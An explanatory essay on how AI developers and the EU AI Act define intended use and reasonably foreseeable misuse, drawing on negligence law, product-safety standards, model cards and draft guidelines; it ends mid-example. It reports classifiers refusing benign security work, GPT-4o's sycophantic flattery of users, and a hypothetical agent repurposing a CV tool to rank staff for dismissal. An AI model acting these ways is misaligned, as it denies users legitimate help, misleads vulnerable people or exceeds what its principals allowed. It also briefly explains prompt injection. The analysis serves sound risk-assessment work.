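# How AI developers define reasonably foreseeable users and misuse in risk assessments

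## What "reasonably foreseeable" means and where it enters an AI risk assessment

A risk assessment of an AI model starts with decisions about who will use the model and what they will do with it. Laws and safety standards generally call for the developer, the company that builds the model and puts it on the market, to consider both intended uses and unintended uses that are "reasonably foreseeable". The phrase comes from negligence law and ordinary product safety. Neither field ties it to a fixed probability, so developers have considerable discretion over what counts as reasonably foreseeable.

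In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. Staff also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but no pre-release test tracked sycophancy. By then, many people were asking ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", a use that the company had seen less of a year earlier and that "wasn't a primary focus".

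People can ask a chatbot about a failing marriage without tricking it or breaking any rules. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's researchers were studying emotional reliance, though that work had not reached the release process. OpenAI had therefore thought of something close to the problem, but whether it should have tested for that problem depends on what "reasonably foreseeable" requires.

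### From negligence law to product safety

Under negligence law, people who harm others through carelessness owe them compensation. According to Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), early English common law held wrongdoers liable for the direct consequences of their acts, whether or not anyone could have predicted them. In the nineteenth century, as industry brought new dangers, judges began to require that a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. argued in 1881 that the law should excuse only people who "neither did nor could, with due care, have foreseen" that their conduct would hurt someone. Under his test, people who failed to foresee a harm would still be liable if they could have foreseen it by taking due care.

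Two New York decisions then applied the idea to people as well as events. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Justice Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that a manufacturer could owe a duty of care to people who had bought nothing from it, if their injury was foreseeable. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railway guard accidentally dislodged a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured a distant bystander. Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because she stood outside the foreseeable zone of danger. A developer makes the same kind of judgment about who could foreseeably be harmed when it lists the people its model may affect.

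Most American courts can find a defendant negligent even if the defendant could not have predicted the exact injury. Abungu uses an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of foreseeable dangers.

Whether a danger counts as foreseeable therefore depends heavily on how it is described. *Foreseeability Conventions* summarises the objection, made by critics of the doctrine, that almost any event is foreseeable under an abstract description and unforeseeable under a detailed one. In the case of the GPT-4o update, it is easy to predict that some distressed people will rely on a friendly chatbot. It is much harder to predict that a new training signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together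 with several other changes, will weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. The broader description is the useful one for choosing tests, because testers have to choose them before anyone knows the mechanism. But a description as broad as "someone may come to harm" doesn't help a tester decide what to test.

In product safety, designers are expected to foresee misuse. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish Guide 51, which advises the people who write safety standards. The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), already included foreseeable misuse in its scope. The third, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines it as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". According to a note, this includes the behaviour of all types of users,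 such as the elderly, children and persons with disabilities. A designer who plans only for careful, healthy adults has therefore not considered all foreseeable misuse. The EU's AI Act has a similar definition, which adds misuse arising from interaction with other systems.

In Guide 51, "misuse" does not imply blame, so a toddler who chews on a remote control is misusing it. Writers on AI often use the word more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it only for actors who deliberately use AI to cause harm. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, also includes users who misuse a system without knowing it. "Malicious use" is a clearer name for the deliberate kind. The difference matters because a developer who takes "misuse" to mean attacks will write tests about attackers, which is roughly what OpenAI's launch-blocking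 tests were.

Asking a chatbot for personal advice may not be misuse. ISO/IEC define intended use by the information that comes with a product or, where there is none, by "generally understood patterns of usage". So if a company says little about what its chatbot is for, common usage determines its intended use. *Guidance use conditions in standards* also recognises that some uses outside the manufacturer's stated purpose, such as maintenance of medical equipment, are not misuse. Under Guide 51, unintended uses also need attention if the collective experience of users makes them readily predictable. On this reading, OpenAI could not have excluded personal advice from its risk assessment merely because it had not planned for that use.

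The product-safety tradition has a gap too. ISO's Guide 50 (2014), on child safety, covers products that children are likely to come into contact with, even if they weren't designed for children. But it deals only with bodily harm, not the psychological harm that was a large part of the worry about GPT-4o.

### Conceivable, foreseeable, probable, foreseen

People often confuse conceivable, foreseeable, probable and foreseen uses. A use is conceivable if somebody can imagine it, foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would expect that people might do it, and probable if it is likely to happen. It is foreseen only if someone at the developer thought of it.

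The High Court of Australia's decision in *Roads and Traffic Authority of NSW v Dederer* (2007) distinguishes them. Young people had been jumping and diving from a bridge in New South Wales since soon after its completion in 1959, in later years despite signs forbidding it, and nobody had reported an injury. In 1998 a fourteen-year-old, Philip Dederer, dived in, hit the bed of the estuary and became partially paraplegic.

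Justice Gummow, in the majority, relied on an earlier ruling under which any risk that is not "far-fetched or fanciful" is foreseeable, even if it is extremely unlikely. The road authority disputed that it had known about the diving. Gummow thought this was irrelevant because foreseeability is an objective matter, and he found it beyond belief that the authority could not foresee the conduct its signs warned against. The same reasoning could apply to a developer whose usage policy bans an activity. Gummow considered probability separately, and faulted the lower court for focusing on how often people dived rather than how often a dive would cause injury. The injury was grave but its probability was low, and the proposed precautions, a modified handrail at about $108,000 and new fencing at about $150,000, were of doubtful use. The signs were a reasonable response, and the authority won by three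 judges to two.

A foreseeable use belongs in the assessment, and probability, severity and cost then bear on what the developer should do about it. The New South Wales statute quoted in Mondaq's *The balancing act* keeps these stages distinct, with separate tests for whether the person knew or ought to have known of the risk, whether the risk was "not insignificant", and whether a reasonable person would have taken precautions. The American *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a scholarly summary of the law excerpted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, combines foresight and probability into a single factor for courts to weigh, the "foreseeable likelihood" of harm. The threshold for foreseeability also varies, since "readily predictable", the phrase in Guide 51, seems stricter than "not far-fetched". A developer who promises to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse without defining the term could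 mean either.

Some invented numbers show how a rare use can be entirely foreseeable. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it in some particular dangerous way, independently of the others. For any one user the chance is negligible. Across all of them the developer should expect ten such uses a year, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%.

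If one in fifty of these uses ends in serious harm, the expected number of harms is 0.2 a year, and the chance of at least one is about 18% in the first year and 63% over five years. With only two hundred users, the chance that the dangerous use occurs at all in a given year falls to one in 5,000. The use is no harder to imagine or predict than before, but the case for an expensive test is much weaker.

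Nearly forty years without a reported injury helped the road authority. ISO/IEC warn against relying too heavily on such a record, because the absence of an incident history "does not necessarily imply a low risk". In any case, a newly updated AI model has no such record.

The opposite confusion can arise when a use becomes common that nobody had good reason to expect. OpenAI's remark about how much the use of its models for personal advice had grown within a year reads a little like a claim that this happened, but the company's own research on emotional reliance makes that claim hard to accept in full.

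### The steps of an assessment

Researchers who study harm after the event can sometimes avoid judging whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examines 1,901 AI incidents, instructs its coders to separate intended uses from misuse but not to judge foreseeability, "which is a legal question". A developer has to make that judgement before release, at the start of the risk assessment.

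In ISO/IEC's procedure the likely users come first, including vulnerable consumers and other people whom the product affects. Next come the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, and only then the hazards, the estimate of risk and its reduction. An assessment of an AI model can follow much the same order. Take personal advice again:

1. **Identify users and uses.** The developer lists people in distress among its users, and advice about their lives among the uses.
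2. **Write scenarios.** A risk scenario describes a path from the model through a person and a use to a harm. Here, a user in a manic state announces that he has stopped his medication, and the chatbot congratulates him. AI safety researchers speak of a "threat model", which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likens to Guide 51's "hazardous event", an event that can cause harm.
3. **Test.** Staff run many conversations of this sort and count how often the model endorses the decision.
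4. **Judge the remaining risk.** They set that rate, after any fixes, against the number of such conversations and the severity of the harm, and decide whether to release.
5. **Monitor.** After release they watch complaints and samples of use for harm that the tests missed.

Each step builds on the one before. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), for instance, assessors write detailed scenarios "for each identified risk pathway". If nobody lists people in distress at step 1, no scenario includes them, no test produces a score for them, and the release decision rests on the other scores. Something similar happened at OpenAI. Some expert testers reported, correctly, that the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation measured what they had noticed. The existing evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial liked the model, so the company released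 it.

Developers can still discover uses they left out at the start, either through monitoring or through red teaming, in which people attack or probe a model to find its faults. OpenAI saw that something was wrong within two days of completing the release, but by then the update had reached users. Two days could be too long for a harm more sudden or less reversible than bad advice.

Some evidence suggests that risk identification, the opening step, is weak across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve companies and found a median score of 16% for risk identification, with OpenAI highest at 32%. Nine of the twelve monitored only two to four areas of risk, and most did not explain their choice. Almost all scored zero on finding new kinds of risk. These grades cover only what companies have published, and some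 may do more in private. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly finds that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

### The documents, and what they describe

A developer's view of its users is usually spread over several documents. Its safety framework is its published policy for assessing and limiting the most severe risks. OpenAI's, the Preparedness Framework, deals with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the users it covers are mostly attackers. A model card or system card is released with a particular model and describes its uses, limits and test results. A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do. Regulation can also require the developer to consider people and uses that none of its own documents mention.

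These documents do not cover every release. OpenAI describes its safety testing in system cards for big new launches, but the April 2025 update was one of several smaller changes. The company later admitted that it had said too little about these changes in its release notes.

It also matters whether a document describes a model or a system. A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output, and a system is the product built around it. GPT-4o is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that adds an interface, a memory of earlier conversations and a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions. OpenAI found cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It also repaired the system first, by changing the system prompt on the Sunday night, and began restoring the older model on the Monday.

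The same model may answer billing questions for a bank and power a companion app for teenagers. These products have different users and different predictable misuses, and the model's developer may run neither. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) therefore asks model developers to consider, before release, the reasonably foreseeable features of systems that other companies will build on their models, such as access to software tools. To do this, developers have to predict how both those companies and their customers will behave.

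## Intended uses and intended users

Guide 51 and the AI Act both define misuse in terms of intended use, so whoever states the intended use makes the first decision about what counts as misuse in a risk assessment. For an AI model, that is usually the developer. If a developer sells a chatbot as a writing aid, a user who asks it about chest pain is misusing it in Guide 51's sense, which implies no blame. The same question would be an intended use if the developer sold the chatbot as a health adviser.

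People will foreseeably ask that question in both cases, so a careful assessor would consider it in both. The label still matters, because a developer can more easily deny responsibility for a bad answer if it never invited the question. Under the AI Act, the stated purpose largely determines whether the rules for high-risk systems apply to a product. Developers therefore have a reason to describe their purposes narrowly to regulators, though they have just as good a reason to describe them broadly to customers.

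### The fields of a model card

Developers inherited their way of stating purposes from a time of much narrower models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed a document to accompany each trained model, with a section on intended use that has three fields:

- **Primary intended uses.** The developer states whether it had general or specific tasks in mind, such as recognising plants worldwide or only in the Pacific Northwest.
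- **Primary intended users.** The developer states whether it made the model for entertainment, for hobbyists or for businesses, which gives readers some idea of how robust the model is likely to be.
- **Out-of-scope uses.** The developer names technology that people might confuse with the model, and related settings in which they might try to use it.

One of the proposal's example out-of-scope entries warns against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Another restricts a classifier to black-and-white images and refers readers to a different one for colour. Both address honest mistakes that would simply give users poor results. Under the proposal, developers could define the uses in the first field "as broadly or narrowly" as they liked.

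Model cards became common, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) keeps all three fields but adds "potential misuse cases" to the third, out-of-scope uses. It also covers the users' expected level of expertise, which matters when a mistake that an expert would catch could mislead a beginner.

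*Building Trust* (2024) proposed a separate "Scope" field for known problems that the model's producer has "no intent or ability to resolve". In its example, the producer of a language model with no protections declares prompt injection out of scope. (In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email.) The field is meant to help companies choose a model and to spare its producer pointless bug reports. Such a warning is useful, but the attack is still foreseeable, and the problem passes to the companies that build on the model.

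### Exclusions in current system cards

In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) describes two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 is "for general use", with added safeguards that block tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.2 versions, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to its November 2026 announcement. Fable is thus intended for almost anyone, and Mythos for vetted professionals.

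Anthropic blocks some biology tasks because the model might do them well, whereas the exclusions in the 2018 proposal are for tasks a model does badly. For example, the makers of a black-and-white image classifier would exclude colour photographs.

Blocking also affects people the company never meant to exclude. Fable 5.1 had greater cyber capabilities than its predecessor, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. The company accepted that they would "continue to block some benign or borderline uses". It had reduced these errors since the launch of Fable 5, but the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another of its models. An intended user with an intended use, such as a student doing a harmless security exercise, could therefore still get a refusal.

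OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol by type of request. OpenAI reports that the new model acts more safely when someone asks for help planning a violent attack or committing fraud, and in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. The company says the new model does not refuse harmless requests more often, and that its limits for users under 18 are more consistent. Some of the difficult requests in the tests came from red teaming and others from real use of OpenAI's products, so customers' past behavior helped determine what the company tested.

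A developer's choice of tests can reveal uses that it expects, whether or not it lists them as intended. OpenAI's (2026) system card for GPT-6 Astra reports results on HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. OpenAI presumably ran this test because it expects people to ask the model about their health.

A usage policy also prohibits certain uses, and a customer who ignores it breaks an agreement rather than just disregarding advice, as with an out-of-scope entry in a model card. Whether that breach protects the developer in court is a separate legal question. In a risk assessment, a ban puts the activity outside the intended use but, like the signs on the bridge in *Dederer*, does not make it any less foreseeable.

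### Intended purpose in the AI Act

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use for which its provider (the Act's word for the developer) intends it, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) notes that this purpose is the one the provider specifies in its instructions for use, its promotional or sales materials and statements, and its technical documentation, so private intentions don't count.

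The EU's AI Act classes many systems as high-risk according to their intended use. Its Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's page on the law, *AI Act*, gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements that other providers do not. For Annex III uses, these requirements apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

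The definition suits a plant classifier, whose maker can state its purpose in a sentence. A general-purpose assistant acquires a specific purpose only when a user types a request, and the same assistant may draft a wedding toast and then rank job applicants. Its provider can't list every such use, and neither a broad nor a narrow summary works well. If the provider says the assistant is for any lawful task, ranking applicants becomes an intended use and almost nothing short of a crime counts as misuse. Naming only a handful of tasks turns much of customers' ordinary use into misuse, so the category no longer identifies uses that need special attention.

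The Commission tackled the problem in its draft guidelines, which it published on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. It asks providers of systems with many uses to describe those uses, so that authorities can tell whether any are high-risk. Paragraph 12 of the general principles then deals with providers who describe their systems only in broad terms. It works in this order:

1. The authorities look at everything the provider has written about the system: instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, marketing and technical documentation.
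2. They ask whether these materials present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions".
3. If so, they ask whether the materials consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses.
4. If the materials do neither, high-risk uses count as part of the intended purpose, and the whole system is high-risk. This holds "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

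Providers can't exclude a use simply by forbidding it in the terms of service if their "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promotes it. The Commission wants them to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all their materials. Smith (2026) observed in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that this contradicts assumptions some people had made about general-purpose assistants.

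The fourth step uses "reasonably foreseeable" differently from the Act's definitions, which apply the phrase to misuse. The Commission describes misuse in paragraph 10 as use outside the intended purpose, but two paragraphs later it uses "reasonably foreseeable" to help decide what falls within that purpose. A foreseeable high-risk use of a broadly marketed assistant could then count as part of its intended purpose, even though someone reading only the definitions might have called it misuse.

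The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are also not final. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The May draft was still the latest text in early December.

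### A chat assistant that sorts CVs

Suppose a company sells a general chat assistant. Its terms of service forbid customers to use the assistant for hiring decisions, but a video on its website shows a manager uploading two hundred CVs and asking for the ten best. The instructions describe the assistant as a helper for "any task at work", and the technical documentation does not mention recruitment.

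Whether the manager in the video is doing something high-risk depends on how the AI is used. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the key test as whether the system "materially influences" a decision about a person. A tool that filters, scores or ranks candidates will typically do so, and choosing ten CVs out of two hundred counts as filtering. A tool that puts CVs into a common format, finds duplicates or plans interviews may not be high-risk, provided that it does not affect the substance of the decision.

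The company might reply that it forbids hiring *decisions*, and that the manager in the video still decides whom to hire. But the manager may never read the other 190 applications, in which case the assistant has greatly influenced who gets the job.

The company's terms exclude CV sorting, but its video promotes that use by example. Under paragraph 12, the exclusion alone is therefore not enough to remove CV sorting from the intended purpose, and the assistant is high-risk. The company would need to assess and test the assistant as a recruitment tool, even though its terms tell customers not to use it as one.

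If the company deletes the video and changes nothing else, the result is less certain. The terms exclude hiring decisions, but the instructions still invite customers to use the assistant for any task at work. The Commission wants limits to appear across all materials, which suggests that one clause in the terms is not enough. However, the company's materials no longer promote using the assistant for hiring, and the draft's warning about bare exclusions is aimed at companies that promote the use they forbid.

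A more thorough company would repeat the exclusion in its instructions, sales pages and technical documents, and might replace the video with one that shows the assistant only putting CVs into a common format. Paragraph 12 should then not apply to the company. An employer who still had the assistant rank applicants would be acting outside the intended purpose, so the use that the company once advertised would now be misuse. It would be hard for the company to call that misuse unforeseeable, because it had warned against it in four places.

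### Whether the user sets the purpose

Some lawyers and companies would say that the employer gave the assistant its purpose by choosing to use it to rank applicants. DLA Piper starts from this position. It argues that the user determines the specific use of a multi-purpose system, and so defines its intended purpose "in the regulatory sense" and may take on a provider's obligations. The firm adds that paragraph 12 complicates this argument because it effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes.

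This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intended use. Article 25 of the Act provides stronger evidence. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk can acquire a provider's duties. The clause expressly includes general-purpose systems, so the legislators must have thought that at least some of them would not be high-risk to begin with.

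Who is responsible therefore depends on whether the assistant was high-risk when it went on sale. If it was not, an employer who uses it to rank applicants has changed its purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If it was already high-risk under paragraph 12, that use does not change its purpose, and the provider's duties stay with the company that made it.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for companies that sell software to businesses, wants the employer to be responsible. BSA argues in its July response to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), that a customer who puts a general-purpose system to any high-risk use changes its purpose under Article 25. It points out that the original provider may neither see nor control what customers do. It also asks for clear examples of contractual limits sufficient to exclude high-risk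 uses, which suggests that software companies are unsure about cases like the one without the video.

BSA sharpened its criticism two months later in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It argues that no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system, so paragraph 12 would turn a test of purpose into "a capability test". BSA wants the Commission to delete the language about feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses.

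This criticism overstates what the Commission is asking for. Paragraph 12 concerns what providers write and show, and a provider who coherently limits the purpose does not have to make the excluded use impossible. The criticism is stronger when a provider has sold its assistant for every purpose and never mentioned hiring. What the provider "intended" is then inferred largely from what the model can do, which is not what the word normally means.

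Banks have a different concern because they buy AI systems more often than they sell them. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, describes a member that puts its own name on a general-purpose assistant and uses it for nothing high-risk. The bank fears that this rebranding could make it the provider of a high-risk system if the original provider has not done "enough" to exclude high-risk uses. Banks usually cannot see the training data or test results they would need to fulfil a provider's duties.

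AFME's *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) proposes presuming a high-risk purpose only where there is positive evidence that the provider "actively promotes or facilitates" the use. Technical restrictions would count in the provider's favour. The association also asks whether classification should depend on how likely a high-risk use is rather than on what the system could theoretically do. The proposed presumption would still apply to the company with the CV video, but not to a company that merely offered help with any task at work.

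That seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "intended" than the Commission's rule, but it gives companies a reason not to mention high-risk uses. A company could sell an assistant for all purposes and deliberately avoid mentioning hiring. Each small employer that tried it on CVs would then become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would have far fewer lawyers than a bank and face the same lack of information that AFME complains of on banks' behalf.

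### Expected use in the Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable models can also commit to reporting how people actually use them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the underlying obligations. A company that signs up to the chapter agrees to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees such models, before putting the model on the market.

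Measure 7.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the developer's report to describe "how the model has been used and is expected to be used". This includes use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, so the developer's own staff are among the users. The developer must also specify how it intends the model to behave, list the topics the model should refuse, and provide the system prompt.

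A company can change its intended uses, but not its expected uses, by rewriting a web page. If usage data showed employers using a chat assistant to rank applicants every week, the company that made it would have to expect that use to continue, whatever it wrote in its terms. A new kind of model may have no such data, so Measure 7.3 requires developers to explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems.

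Developers also have to keep the report current. Under Measure 7.6, a material change in how people use the model can be a reason for an update if it seriously undermines the developer's case that the systemic risks are acceptable. A company must also send a new version of the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. The growth in personal advice that OpenAI noticed in 2025 was this kind of change in use, and a developer that reviewed expected uses twice a year would have had a good chance of recording it.

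A developer can document a use without testing the model for it. The risk analysis in these reports concerns systemic risks, and an employer's unfair shortlist of job applicants is probably not one. A developer could therefore report to the AI Office that thousands of businesses sort CVs with its model, and still have no duty under the Code to find out how well the model sorts them.

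## Reasonably foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

If a company coherently excludes hiring from the purpose of its chat assistant, an employer who ranks applicants with it is misusing it. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

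### The parts of the definition

Misuse has to fall outside the intended purpose, which includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies. People can therefore misuse a system even when they use it for the task the provider sells it for. For example, if a provider restricts an X-ray tool to adult patients, a radiologist who runs a child's X-ray through it is misusing it. If the tool makes a mistake on an adult's X-ray, nobody has misused it, and the provider has to treat the mistake as a risk of the intended purpose.

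The definition uses the words "may result from", so a misuse need only be a possible result of reasonably foreseeable behaviour. A provider can't ignore a misuse just because most customers would never attempt it.

The definition refers to "human behaviour" in general, so the person misusing the system could be a customer, a customer's employee or a stranger. It sets no conditions on that person's motive, competence or obedience to the law.

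The wording on other systems is less clear, because "reasonably foreseeable" might describe only the human behaviour or also the interaction with them. It is more plausible that it describes both. Otherwise, providers would have to consider interactions that nobody could predict, which makes little sense in a definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" unchanged, as the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page shows. It did rewrite the next definition in the list, "safety component".

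### A narrower version in recital 65

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles but are not legally binding. *Recital 65* of the AI Act, available on the European Commission's website, covers risk management and describes foreseeable misuse in noticeably different words from the articles.

| | Article 3(13) | Recital 65 |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the misuse must be | It "may result" | It may "be reasonably expected to result" |
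| Human behaviour | "Reasonably foreseeable" | "Readily predictable" |
| Other systems | Included | Missing from the sentence on misuse |
| Setting | Not mentioned | The characteristics and use of the particular system |

All of these differences narrow the term, or at least allow a narrower reading. The phrase "readily predictable" comes from Guide 51, the product-safety guide, and suggests behaviour a designer could predict without much effort. A provider who worked only from the recital would also have no clear reason to consider another company's AI agent. That omission may be accidental, since the recital elsewhere mentions risks from a system's interaction with its environment. In any case, a recital cannot override an article, so providers should work from Article 3(13).

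The recital also states that mitigating foreseeable misuse "should not require specific additional training for the high-risk AI system", although it encourages providers to consider such training. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* paraphrases this as training "of the AI" and concludes that providers need not retrain a model for every misuse scenario but should document the scenarios and warn about them.

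A warning is not always enough. The recital makes an exception only for extra training of the AI system, and a provider can also change the interface, check inputs or limit what users can do. Article 9(5) (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to first reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". They must then add controls for the risks they can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

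### What providers must do about misuse

The main duties concerning foreseeable misuse are in Articles 9, 13 and 14, which apply only to high-risk systems. If a company successfully excludes hiring and every other high-risk use of its chat assistant, the assistant is not high-risk, so these articles do not require the company to plan for employers who use it for hiring anyway. Article 25 covers this case instead, and under it such an employer can become the provider.

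For systems that are high-risk, Article 9(2) sets out a risk management process with four steps:

- **(a)** The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose.
- **(b)** The provider estimates and evaluates the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
- **(c)** The provider evaluates other risks that appear in data from post-market monitoring, which means watching how people use the system after release.
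- **(d)** The provider adopts measures against the risks identified in step (a).

Article 9(2) mentions misuse only in step (b), which covers the evaluation of risks. Read literally, it requires providers to evaluate misuse risks, but not to identify them beforehand or address them afterwards.

The drafting history probably explains this. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023) analyses the Commission's original proposal, in which step (a) covered all known and foreseeable risks of a system. The Council, which represents member states' governments, wanted to limit step (a) to the intended purpose and delete the step on misuse. The final law narrows step (a), much as the Council wanted, but keeps the misuse step.

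Other provisions mostly close the gap. Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which include the misuse risks from step (b). Under Recital 65, providers should also mitigate the risks of foreseeable misuse. And a provider could hardly evaluate a risk without first identifying it.

Another of the Council's proposals did become law. Article 9(3) limits the risk management process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. A provider could therefore accept that a misuse is foreseeable and still argue that no reasonable design would prevent it.

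The testing rules are weaker on misuse. Article 9(6) requires tests to ensure that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose, and Article 9(8) requires thresholds that suit this purpose, but neither paragraph mentions misuse. Providers must also use tests to identify the most appropriate risk management measures, which arguably include measures against misuse. However, a company that tested only intended use could cite much of the text in its defence.

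The process does not cover unforeseeable misuse until someone notices it. Schuett points out that step (c) then covers it, because a provider with data showing the misuse has to evaluate the risk.

Article 13 requires providers to inform deployers, in the instructions for use, of known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks. Article 14 requires human oversight that aims to prevent or minimise the same risks, particularly where they persist despite the other requirements. The instructions also help define the intended purpose, so an otherwise ordinary use may count as misuse if the provider restricts it there.

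### A busy doctor

Teichmann uses a busy doctor as an example of foreseeable misuse through automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated result too readily. For instance, a radiologist with a long queue might stop examining scans and simply approve the suspicious areas marked by a diagnostic aid, after months of good results. Article 14 requires providers to help the people who oversee a system stay aware of this tendency, so a provider could hardly call it unforeseeable.

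This case depends on whether the radiologist has gone outside the intended purpose. If the instructions tell doctors to examine every scan themselves, the radiologist has broken a condition of use, and this is misuse. If the instructions don't mention it, the radiologist is arguably using the aid as intended. The over-reliance is then a risk of intended use, which the provider must identify in step (a) and address in step (d). A provider would therefore gain nothing by leaving the condition out, because the duty to address risks of intended use is more explicit than the duty to address misuse.

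How much the provider has to do is arguable. A sentence in the manual is easy to add, but a tired radiologist may never read it. The provider could instead hide the marks until the radiologist has recorded an independent reading. Article 9(5) favours this kind of design change. It also requires the provider to consider the deployer's expected training and the context of use, which here would include the long queue.

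### Another company's agent

Suppose a company sells a tool that scores CVs for recruitment. One of its customers tells an AI agent from another developer to find savings in the staff budget. Although nobody at any of the three companies planned it, the agent sends current employees' annual reviews to the CV tool and uses the scores to propose dismissals.

Ranking staff for dismissal is outside the tool's purpose, and no person chose to use the tool in this way. Whether this counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse therefore depends on the phrase "interaction with other systems", which is missing from the misuse sentence in recital 65. The provider offers the tool to other software, so it should expect agents to send documents other than CVs, though it might argue that it could not have predicted this particular call. As in negligence law, whether the event was foreseeable depends on how broadly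 one describes it.

It is also unclear whose risk assessment should cover the combination. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines treat linked systems as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The same applies to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The combination might then have its own provider, perhaps the customer or the agent's developer. Dismissals might also be part of its intended purpose.

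That wouldn't excuse the CV tool's provider from evaluating foreseeable misuse of its own tool. The draft rule is about whether a system is high-risk, and it partly aims to stop companies from splitting up a product to avoid the requirements. The provider could take some simple precautions against misuse, such as rejecting documents that aren't job applications.

### A fraud ring

Suppose a fraud ring bribes a lender's employee and runs thousands of stolen identities through the lender's high-risk credit-scoring system to find the ones that would get the largest loans. This use is plainly outside the system's intended purpose. Whether it counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse under the Act depends on whether deliberate crime is "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour".

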